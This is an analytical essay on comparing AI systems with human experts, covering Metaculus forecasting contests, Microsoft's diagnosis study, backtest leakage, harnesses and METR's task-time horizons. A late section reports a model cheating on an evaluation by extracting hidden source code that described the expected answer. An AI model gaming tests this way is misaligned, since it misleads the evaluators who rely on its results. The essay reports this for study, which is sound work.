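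The average is the better measure, because a forecaster can win most questions by being overconfident. Suppose every event on a list has a 90 per cent chance of happening. Someone who always says 95 per cent will beat someone who always says 90 on nine questions out of ten, gaining 5.4 points each time. On the tenth, the overconfident forecaster will lose 69 points and end up behind. The 64 per cent figure still suggests that the Pros were usually a little closer to the truth, and that a few large errors erased most of their lead.

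### Why the individual rankings looked so different

When Metaculus ranked Pros and bots together as individuals on the 99 shared questions, Pros took the top nine places in spring. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, came tenth, and only one Pro finished below it. People look clearly ahead in this ranking, although the team result suggests a near-draw.

A ranking can make small differences look large. The Pro in ninth place averaged 20.57 points per question and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.49, on a scale that compares each entrant with all the others. The uncertainty on each average was about six or seven points in either direction. Nine Pros finished in the top ten, but their results are not independent evidence because the Pros could read one another's forecasts. One person's good idea could raise the scores of all ten Pros.

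The ranking also used total points, which put bots at a disadvantage when they left questions unanswered. Preseen-Chestnut had a higher average score (23.16 points) than six of the ten Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. The team score did not penalise unanswered questions.

Combining forecasts helped the bots. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Averaging reduces errors that forecasters do not share, and the bots had worked separately. The Pros had exchanged information before Metaculus combined their forecasts, so they may have gained less from averaging, though Wilson did not measure this.

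In summer, the individual ranking moved closer to the team result. Wilson reports that four Pros beat every bot and that Pros held six of the top ten places.

Adding more bots can make a team worse. In spring, performance began to decline beyond ten bots and levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. The extra bots were weaker, and if many of them make the same mistake, the median moves towards it. Comparing selected bots with selected people is reasonable, because someone who needs a forecast can choose the better bots, but the result is weak evidence of how well a typical bot forecasts.

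### What 99 questions can show

In spring the Pros led by 1.25 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.247. The interval for the difference, from −4.87 to 2.37, includes both a sizeable advantage for the Pros and a smaller one for the bots, so the contest did not establish that the Pros were better or that the teams were equal.

The interval also shows how many questions it would take to find out. With 99 questions, a 95 per cent interval extends about 1.98 standard errors on each side of the average. Half the width of the spring interval is 3.62, so the standard error is 3.62/1.98, or about 1.83. The standard error equals the standard deviation of the scores on individual questions divided by the square root of the number of questions:

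standard deviation = 1.83 × √99 ≈ 18

A lead of 1.25 points is small compared with a typical variation of 18 points from one question to the next. Suppose that the Pros' true advantage is exactly 1.25, and that Metaculus wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. Statisticians call this 80 per cent power. The number of questions needed is approximately

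n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (true gap)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With a standard deviation of 18 and a gap of 1.25, n is about 1,700 questions, 17 times as many as the contest had. A one-sided test, which looks only for an advantage for the Pros, would need about 1,300.

With 99 questions, Metaculus had only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points in a two-sided test. A non-significant result was therefore likely whether the teams were equal or the Pros were slightly better. The contest could reliably detect only gaps of about five points or more. That was enough for the large differences of early 2025, but not for the smaller gap between the teams now. Running 17 more contests would not fully solve the problem, because the bots would change in the meantime.

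These calculations treat the questions as independent. If several depend on the same oil shock or election, the 99 questions provide less information than 99 independent ones would, and the interval is too narrow. Metaculus gives lower weights to some related questions when it ranks the bots, but it weights all the shared questions equally. The interval also accounts only for chance in which questions came up, although another ten Pros might have scored differently.

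### When two teams count as equal

A claim of parity needs a margin set in advance, because evaluators who have seen the results can choose one wide enough to get the answer they want. In a standard equivalence test, evaluators calculate a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the teams' scores and declare the teams equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. The interval is 90 per cent because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one for each direction.

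With a margin of five points, roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 76 per cent and giving it 80, the teams would have passed in spring, when the 90 per cent interval ran from about −4.3 to 1.8. They would have failed in summer, although the score was closer to zero. Wilson gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the summer score of −0.26, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 and a 90 per cent interval from about −5.6 to 5.0. The p-value is not strong evidence of equality, because it is high partly as a result of the imprecision of the summer score.

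The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is not evidence of progress either, because its p-value is 0.784. The average score across the two contests, weighted towards the more precise one, is about −1.0, with a 95 per cent interval from about −4.1 to 2.1. The two years of data therefore suggest that the gap has narrowed greatly, but they do not show which side is now ahead.

A narrower margin requires many more questions. If the two teams were equally good and the scores varied as much as in spring, it would take about 110 questions to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that the teams are equal to within five points. A margin of two points would take about 700 questions, and a margin of one point about 2,800. The sensible margin depends on how the forecasts will be used. A newspaper could probably ignore a two-point difference, while a fund that bets on thousands of events might not.

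Many users, such as a company that can get forecasts much more cheaply from bots, only need to know that the bots are not much worse than the professionals. They can ignore the upper end of the interval. With a margin of five points, the spring result would also have met this test.

### Why the winner of a large contest is partly lucky

Luck affects who comes first more than it affects how two teams chosen in advance compare. In spring, the 95 per cent intervals for the top ten bots' average scores were about 8.5 points wide, which implies a standard error of about 2.1 points. If all 173 bots had been equally good and their luck had been independent, the highest scorer would still have finished nearly six points above the average by luck alone, which could have looked like a clear win.

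The bots differed in skill, so the winner probably had both skill and luck. But the average scores of the top ten ranged only from 13.2 to 18.9, and Wilson concludes that none clearly stood out from the others. The first-place bot may well have been less accurate than the fourth-place bot. The risk of mistaking luck for skill is greatest in contests that anyone can enter.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup, which an AI system won for the first time on 5 September 2026, is a contest of that kind. Metaculus invites "forecasters new and experienced" to enter. According to *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live*, there are three cups a year, each lasting four months, with new questions every Monday and a prize fund of $5,000. Bots may enter but cannot win prizes, according to *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament*. The Metaculus competition rules allow people to use AI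 tools as long as their final forecasts reflect their own decisions.

The cup's scoring rewards accuracy, but also answering many questions, starting early and updating quickly. Metaculus compares each forecaster's log score with those of everyone else on the question, averages the difference over the time the question is open, and adds up the results across questions. A skipped question earns zero, and so does every day before a forecaster's first prediction. Someone who averages 20 points on all 50 questions gets 1,000, while someone who averages 25 on 30 of them gets 750. Forecasters also gain by updating as soon as news breaks, since an outdated forecast keeps counting until they replace it.

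These rules suit bots, which can check every question several times a day. The contests against the Pros scored forecasts at only one moment, so nobody had to keep updating. A person with a job and a family might forecast better than a bot when both forecast at the same time, but still finish behind it in the cup because they update less often.

A bot can rank high among all entrants but only near the middle among those who answered most of the questions. In the spring 2026 cup, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in a field with 1,130 people, which puts it in the top 3 per cent. It also came 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, because everyone who beat it was in that group.

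In the summer cup that ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

Astral Codex Ten cites the cup as evidence that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters or overtaken them, and there is a good case for this reading. Nobody knew the answers when the contest began, so leakage from old news could not explain the win. The bots faced hundreds of people, some very good and some probably using AI themselves. Taking three of the top five places is also harder to attribute to luck than taking one. Constant updating is more than a quirk of the scoring, because people who want an up-to-date forecast benefit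 from it.

On a more cautious reading, the cup shows that bots can compete near the top of an open field, but not that they forecast better than the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) calls recent tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". He wrote this two weeks before the cup ended, when a bot was already leading. He works with Preseen, a company that makes one of the competing bots, so he had no obvious reason to play down the bots' success. He also thinks AI forecasters are now close to top human performance.

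The leaders were close in the 20 August standings, which de Neufville reproduces. The first-placed bot had 661 points, 128 more than the fifth-placed one. If scores in the cup vary from question to question about as much as the top Pro's did in the spring contest, chance alone gives a total over 50 questions a standard error of about 230 points. This comparison is rough, because the cup averages scores over time and forecasters often share the same luck, but a few questions could clearly have changed the order. People held second and third place on 20 August, but a bot finished second.

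Preseen's bot came third in the spring cup, behind two people, but did not make the top five in summer. Astral Codex Ten wrote after the spring cup that such contests involve a "heavy dose of luck" and concluded that people and AI were realistically in a statistical dead heat. It is right about the luck, but its conclusion goes too far, because a handful of places is too little evidence to distinguish a dead heat from a modest advantage for either side.

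The cup also has no fixed human team, since its entrants change from season to season. A win by one bot means little without knowing how many strong bots entered. On 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places. If all ten leaders had been equally skilled, the chance that one of the five bots would win would have been 50%.

The cautious reading fits the evidence better, mainly because of the contests against the Pros. Those contests used a human team chosen in advance and gave everyone the same deadline. The bots lost both 2026 contests, but only by a few points. Systems at about that level should occasionally win the cup, especially under rules that reward constant attention. Neither contest tested long-range forecasting, since almost all the questions concerned the next few months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he thinks people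 still have an edge over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

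## Giving both sides the same information and tools

In the Metaculus contests, the Pros could talk to one another and the bots could not. Whether this was unfair depends on what Metaculus wanted to find out. An evaluator can set equal conditions, giving both sides the same documents and tools, or normal conditions, letting each side work as it would in practice.

Testing under equal conditions shows who makes better use of the same material, so it suits a researcher who wants to know how well a system reasons. Before a hospital changes how it diagnoses patients, it needs to know which of two services gives better results, so a test under normal conditions suits it better.

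Suppose a doctor diagnoses 50 per cent of a set of cases correctly from memory and 70 per cent with reference books, while an AI system gets 60 per cent from memory and 65 per cent with a search tool. The AI system does better when neither can look anything up, but the doctor does better when both can. If an evaluator gives the AI system its search tool but takes away the doctor's books, the system will lead by 15 points. That result is no use to a researcher who wants to compare them without aids, or to a hospital that wants to compare them with the aids they would normally use.

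### Microsoft's diagnosis study

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) compared doctors with an AI system they had built at Microsoft. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. Each began with two or three sentences about a patient, and the doctor or the system could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis.

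A language model with the full case file acted as gatekeeper and revealed a finding only when asked. If the published case did not mention a test, the gatekeeper invented a plausible result, because in early trials the reply "not available" had been a clue to which tests were irrelevant. Another model graded the diagnoses. Microsoft's own doctors regraded 112 of them and disagreed with the model's grade on only five, usually because they thought it too strict.

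The AI system, MAI-DxO, is a scaffold in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. For example, one keeps a list of the most likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests. The most accurate version, which used OpenAI's o3, diagnosed 85.5 per cent of the cases correctly. The 21 human doctors, from the United States and Britain, averaged 19.9 per cent, and the best reached 41 per cent.

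These percentages come from different sets of cases, since the system attempted all 304 and the doctors only the 56 most recent. This probably did not exaggerate the system's lead, because the AI systems tended to do better on those 56 than on the whole set.

The doctors were not allowed to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources. Nori and colleagues explained that the cases are online, so a search might have turned up the answer, and that some search engines show AI-written summaries, so the test might have measured those instead of the doctors. In Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) acknowledged that the doctors had also worked without colleagues or textbooks, and said that this allowed "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

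Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study removed the core resources of modern medical practice. They also thought 21 generalists were too few to support broad conclusions about human diagnosis, and noted that the journal chooses cases because they are unusual.

Microsoft's rule against looking things up is defensible as an attempt at equal conditions, since MAI-DxO, like the doctors, could only question the gatekeeper, order tests and give a diagnosis. But the rule disadvantages a doctor more than a language model, which was trained on a great deal of medical literature. A family doctor may see a particular rare disease once in a career, or never, and can reasonably rely on looking it up.

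The study is a weak test of normal conditions. Seventeen of the 21 doctors worked in primary care, where doctors usually refer such patients to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether evaluators should compare advanced AI systems with individual doctors or with whole hospital teams.

A hospital team would be almost impossible to beat on these cases, because the correct answer is the diagnosis in the published record, which doctors reached with specialists, laboratories and as much time as they needed. That comparison would flatter hospitals, since the journal has little reason to publish cases that nobody solved. But it shows that the doctors' 19.9 per cent is a poor measure of what medicine as a whole can do for such patients.

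None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the study could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. A system that suspects rare illnesses too readily would do well on these cases but could do considerable harm in an ordinary clinic.

### Letting doctors look things up

A later version of the research appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the AI tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, down from more than four times in the 2025 study. This time the doctors could consult reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. The researchers also added 325 cases of patients admitted to hospital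 from the emergency department.

| Test | MAI-DxO | Doctors | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, nothing to look up | 85.5% | 19.9% | 65.6 |
| 2026, journal cases, with reference materials | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 |
| 2026, emergency cases, with reference materials | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 |

The doctors' score on the journal cases rose by 16 points. Reference materials probably explain part of the rise, but the two scores come from separate studies rather than a randomised comparison of doctors working with and without books. The smaller gap on emergency cases suggests that the journal's selection of unusual patients also favoured the AI system.

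Carvalho and colleagues were therefore right that the 2025 result exaggerated the system's advantage, but their objections don't account for all of it, because the system still had a large lead of 33 points on less exotic cases. In 2026, the doctors mainly lacked other people to consult, such as a specialist or a colleague, and a real patient to examine. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of medical AI systems, classes the study as an interactive benchmark and notes that tests in routine care remain rare.

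A study at Beth Israel hospital in Boston came closer to routine care by using the records of real emergency patients. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues first described it in a 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They tested an OpenAI model at three points between a patient's arrival and admission, giving it only the electronic records that the doctors had at each point. The model outperformed two experienced physicians, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of the model's diagnoses were correct or nearly correct, compared with 55 per cent of the physicians'.

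This is a good example of equal conditions, because both sides had the same incomplete notes. But two physicians are a very small sample to support the word "superhuman" in the paper's title. The notes also depended on hospital staff, who had decided what to ask the patient, what to examine and what to write down. The result shows that the model could interpret those notes well, but it does not show whether the model could have produced them.

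### Forecasting the past

Microsoft banned searches because the answers were already online. Forecasting researchers face the same problem when they run a backtest, in which a model forecasts past events as though they were still to come. Backtests are popular because a researcher can score a thousand forecasts in an afternoon instead of waiting months for the outcomes.

The test is fair only if the model knows no more than a forecaster could have known on the earlier date, which is hard to ensure. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) argues that many forms of leakage make such results hard to trust, and urges caution about claims that language models match or exceed human forecasters.

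Searches are an obvious source of leakage. A researcher can ask a search engine for pages from before 1 March, but a newspaper may have updated a February article in April without changing its date, or may list newer stories beside it. The search engine can also get a page's date wrong. Even the ranking of unchanged pages can reveal later events, because search engines may rank old pages partly by the interest they have attracted since. If an obscure official's old interviews appear first, for example, something newsworthy has probably happened to that official since they were published.

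The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose that in December 2025 a researcher collects questions whose outcomes are known, and asks a model to answer them as if it were January. One question is whether the Catholic Church will elect a new pope before 2035. It can be on the list only if the answer is yes, because nobody could be sure of a "no" until 2035. A model could get every question of this kind right by answering "yes" whenever the deadline is later than December 2025. Writing questions from old news reports creates a similar clue, since few people would ask whether a particular bridge will collapse in May unless it did.

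A model may also have learned the outcome in training. Developers state a cutoff date for their training data, but later rounds of training can add newer material. Telling the model to ignore information from after a certain date is unreliable, because it may not be able to identify which of its predictions depend on later events.

People who made their forecasts at the time had none of these advantages, so when a backtest compares a model with their old forecasts, the model may be benefiting from partial hindsight.

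Even a little leakage matters when the scores are close. AIA Forecaster, the system that matched superforecasters on old ForecastBench questions, had a Brier score of 0.108 in its backtest, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median (lower is better). Its developers estimated that leakage affected 1.65 per cent of its search results. That sounds negligible, but if a system reads 20 results per question and the leaks are spread at random, about 28 per cent of questions will have at least one:

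1 − (1 − 0.0165)²⁰ ≈ 0.28

Real leaks probably cluster on fewer questions, and many of them reveal little. But a few useful leaks could change the ranking. Suppose a system is exactly as good as the superforecasters, with a score of 0.111, and leaks improve its score to 0.01 on 3 per cent of the questions. Its overall score will be 0.97 × 0.111 + 0.03 × 0.01, or about 0.108. With a difference this small, a backtest cannot establish whether AIA Forecaster owed its result to leakage.

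Researchers can reduce leakage by saving news articles before the outcomes are known and letting the model search only that archive. They can also include a few questions that nobody could forecast, such as lottery numbers, since a model that gets them right must have seen the answers. Asking about events that haven't happened yet removes the problem, but researchers then have to wait for the outcomes.

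Nori and colleagues used a similar safeguard in medicine. They compared MAI-DxO's results on older cases with its results on the 56 most recent, most of which the journal had published after the models' training data ended. It did about as well on both sets, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its score.

### How much of the result belongs to the scaffold

An AI system's tools can change a result as much as the information it receives. ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the ARC grid puzzles, consists of small interactive games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, reports two scores for OpenAI's new flagship model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with another that used context-management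 features designed by OpenAI. Such features control what information a model has available during a long task, for instance by summarising its earlier moves.

ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure because its Standard harness does not depend on who made the model. This puts models on equal terms with each other, but not necessarily with people. A person playing one of these games remembers what happened ten moves ago without special equipment, so a harness that helps a model do the same arguably removes a handicap that no human player has.

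But a harness can also contain some of its designers' understanding of the task. If they know that players must explore before they act, they can build that strategy into the software, and the model no longer has to discover it. It matters a great deal whether OpenAI's features are closer to a memory or to a hint. One way to find out would be to test whether the same features, unchanged, also help on unrelated long tasks.

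A buyer who gets OpenAI's features along with the model can reasonably rely on the 99.9 per cent figure, but the figure does not show how well the model would work with other software.

In the Microsoft study, the scaffold contributed much less to accuracy. With a simple prompt, o3 alone diagnosed 78.6 per cent of the cases correctly, which accounts for about 59 points of MAI-DxO's 66-point lead over the doctors. Adding one of Microsoft's panels raised accuracy to 81.9 per cent and cut the estimated cost of tests from $7,850 to $4,735 per patient. To reach 85.5 per cent, Microsoft ran several panels in parallel and had another panel choose the final diagnosis, which raised the cost of tests to $7,184. Weaker models gained more from the scaffold, and the average improvement across developers was 11 points.

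### Whether people may use AI

Doctors and forecasters increasingly use AI in their normal work, so evaluators have to decide whether to allow it on the human side. A ban is appropriate if they want to measure unaided human judgement, but it is hard to enforce when participants work from home. Without a ban, the human baseline depends on which AI system participants have and how well they use it, and it will change whenever a better system comes out.

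Tools can make a large difference to human performance. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and colleagues gave some of 991 participants an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. Those with the assistant made forecasts that were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those of a control group. A modern AI system that beats unaided people might therefore still lose to the same people with an assistant.

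An AI system working alone might do better than people who use it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled the results of many earlier experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help where people had been better than the AI system, and to hurt where the system had been better.

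Help from AI can improve a person's results while the person's involvement makes the AI system's results worse. Suppose a person answers 70 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, an AI system answers 80 per cent correctly, and their errors are independent.

| Who is right | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 56% |
| Only the AI system | 24% |
| Only the person | 14% |
| Neither | 6% |

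The person and the system disagree on 38 per cent of the questions. If the person settles these by tossing a coin, the pair will get 56 + 19 = 75 per cent right, which is better than the person alone and worse than the system. To beat the system's 80 per cent, the person has to pick the right answer in more than 24 of every 38 disagreements, or about 63 per cent of them. Someone who always picked correctly would reach 94 per cent. The person's contribution depends on recognising when the system is wrong, which is a different skill from answering the questions.

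The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed predate today's models, but more recent medical results fit the same pattern. In one trial, doctors and an AI system diagnosed cases separately, and the system then wrote a comparison of the two opinions. Doctors with conventional resources were 75 per cent accurate. Those who saw the system's opinion first reached 85 per cent, and those who gave their own first reached 82 per cent. The system alone scored 90 per cent, but this was not statistically significantly different from the doctors' results with AI. The trial is good evidence that the system made doctors more accurate, but it provides no evidence that doctors working with the system were more accurate than the system alone.

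In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested PULSE, a language model that searches the scientific literature, on 82 cases of hormonal disease. The doctors, who ranged from trainees to senior specialists, did worse on rarer diseases, while PULSE did about equally well on rare and common ones. With its help, doctors corrected some of their early mistakes and considered more possible diagnoses, but there was also a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. In the example above, someone who always accepts the system's answer will score 80 per cent, however much they know.

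### Testing people and AI together

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should measure how well people and AI systems perform together. They write that the field usually considers a problem solved when an AI system beats the human baseline by itself. They think this encourages developers to build systems that replace people and to neglect skills such as asking useful questions, expressing uncertainty and adapting to a partner.

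Bansal and colleagues found that making an AI system more accurate can make the team using it less effective, because people find it harder to predict when a complex system will fail. A system that is right 80 per cent of the time and always fails on one familiar kind of case may work better in a team than one that is right 85 per cent of the time and fails unpredictably. A benchmark that tests systems alone would rank the second system higher.

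Kulveit and colleagues would still test AI systems alone, as a cheap first check. For systems under development, they suggest using other AI models as stand-ins for human partners, although these probably don't reproduce people's fatigue, biases and variety. They would reserve tests with real participants mainly for systems close to release. This partly answers the objection that human studies are slow and expensive. Differences in how well people use AI are harder to deal with, and could easily be mistaken for differences between the systems. Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting by measuring this skill.

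Their argument about replacement is uncertain, since companies have strong commercial reasons to automate work whatever the benchmarks measure. The argument about measurement does not depend on it. If a hospital plans to give an AI system to its doctors, it cannot learn how well the two will do together from their separate scores, as the example of the yes-or-no questions shows.

Kulveit and colleagues propose a first experiment using real problems from open-source software projects. Some would go to people alone, some to AI alone, some to people and AI working together in real time, and some to people and AI taking turns. The evaluators would record how many problems each group solved, how long it took, and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI's suggestions. They would also test people without AI before and after they worked with it, to see whether their own skills had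 improved.

The same design would work for Microsoft's cases. Adding a group of doctors who use MAI-DxO would show whether patients are better off when a doctor makes the final decision, or whether doctors overrule the system more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

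## Giving both sides comparable time, money and attempts

Even with the same documents and tools, a person may trail an AI system after an hour and lead it after a week. Each side's performance usually rises with its budget of time, money or attempts, and an evaluator who tests a single budget sees only one point on each performance curve. If the curves cross, the winner depends on which budget the evaluator chose.

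RE-Bench, a benchmark that the AI evaluation nonprofit METR published in 2024, is the standard example of a comparison whose result depends on the time limit. Its seven research-engineering tasks include speeding up a program that trains a language model and repairing a model after someone has shuffled the numbers that represent its words. Human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. When both sides had two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and at 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. Those agents ran on 2024 models, so the result is out of date, but even then a report that gave the scores at only one of these time limits would have misled its readers.

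People spend much of a short session getting started. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a small sample of recordings from similar tasks, people often spent 25 to 75 per cent of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. An agent reads the instructions in seconds, but extra time doesn't help an agent that stops early. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and found that half had failed because the model abandoned the task partway through.

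For RE-Bench, METR added up the time of separate attempts at a task and counted the best result, so the experts' 32 hours are four eight-hour attempts by different people. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean. The best-of-four score is a good estimate of what an employer would get by giving four experts the same task and keeping the best solution. It is a less reliable estimate of what one expert would achieve in four days, since that person could build on the first day's discoveries but might also stay attached to a bad idea.

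An agent can instead split 32 hours into sixteen two-hour runs, the best of which will on average score about 1.8 standard deviations above the agent's mean. The best way to divide the time depends on whether the agent gains more from continuing or from starting again, so evaluators should report the number and length of attempts as well as the total time.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

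Kwa and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so they do not have to choose a time limit. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, however long the model itself takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

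To calculate a horizon, Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes people, h is the model's horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. Kwa and colleagues found that a model's horizon for 80 per cent success was four to six times shorter than its horizon for 50 per cent success. If a model's 50 per cent horizon is ten hours and its 80 per cent horizon is two hours, the formula gives it a 20 per cent chance on a 50-hour task.

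The original collection had about 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They ranged from single steps that take people about a second to projects that take 30 hours. Choosing the right file took three seconds, for example, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies took eight hours. A task's length has to come from one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

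### Who was on the clock

The human baseline for most of the longer tasks came from contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they were new to the code they had to work on. METR paid them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others.

To measure how much familiarity with a project matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from METR's own software and compared their times with those of maintainers, who regularly look after the code. A maintainer fixed an error about a missing file in five minutes, while a contractor took 81 minutes. On the four problems with times for both groups, contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long. They sometimes had to learn what an unfamiliar tool did, whereas the maintainers already knew the code, its past faults and the organisation's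 priorities.

The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. One problem, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half, and the models never fully solved it in about 30 runs. If similar ratios hold elsewhere, a "one-hour task" on METR's scale might take someone who already knows the code between 3 and 12 minutes. The scale is therefore more useful to a company that would otherwise hire a freelancer than to one whose own engineers would do the work. However, four small problems are weak evidence for a general conversion rate.

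A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Failed attempts do not count. On many of the longer tasks, more than half the contractors' attempts failed, so Kwa and colleagues think the recorded lengths may be too short. They also found that their payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess or give up early and move on to a task that paid better.

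Kwa and colleagues calculated a horizon for the contractors in the same way as for the models. It came to only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task, and they consider the figure artificially low. A model with a horizon above 1.5 hours has done better than these contractors under this payment scheme, but this does not show that it is better than software engineers in general.

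*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines a model's horizon as the length of task at which the model's success rate falls to that of METR's contractors. In a sensitivity analysis where properly motivated people do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 drops to 35.9 minutes. The forecast date for reaching human level moves much less, from early to late 2026.

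### Few measured times for long tasks

When METR (2026) enlarged the collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths were estimates. The estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 170 to 729, and METR now warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Timing more people would help, but each attempt at a 40-hour task takes a week of a skilled person's time, and several attempts may fail.

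Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizons much more than their growth. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend would be wrong too.

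The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated from data how difficulty rises with human time and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

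### When a model cheats

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a completed task. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had previously tested with its standard agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs:

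| Treatment of detected cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count the run as a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the run out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count the run as a success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

METR's usual method is to count cheating as failure, which gives 11.3 hours. This makes sense for measuring whether the model will do the work as instructed, but it may underestimate ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated avoids assuming that it could not, but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is too high to be useful. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

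METR recorded the contractors' screens to stop them from cheating, and it discarded attempts in which they used forbidden AI tools. It could do this without much harm because it needed only a typical completion time from people. But it needs a success rate from a model, and discarding runs changes that rate.

### Research work in 2026

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

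These results seem far worse than METR's 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks, and that people who extrapolate METR's chart greatly overestimate how long a research task AI can handle. He is probably right about messiness, since Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length.

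The two sets of hours may also be based on different kinds of people. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a two-to-four-hour task might take a newcomer 5 to 18 times as long, or between 10 and 72 hours. A success rate of 46 per cent on such tasks would be roughly what one would expect from METR's figures. This calculation extrapolates far from a ratio measured on four small software problems, but it shows why nobody should compare two horizons without knowing whose hours they use.

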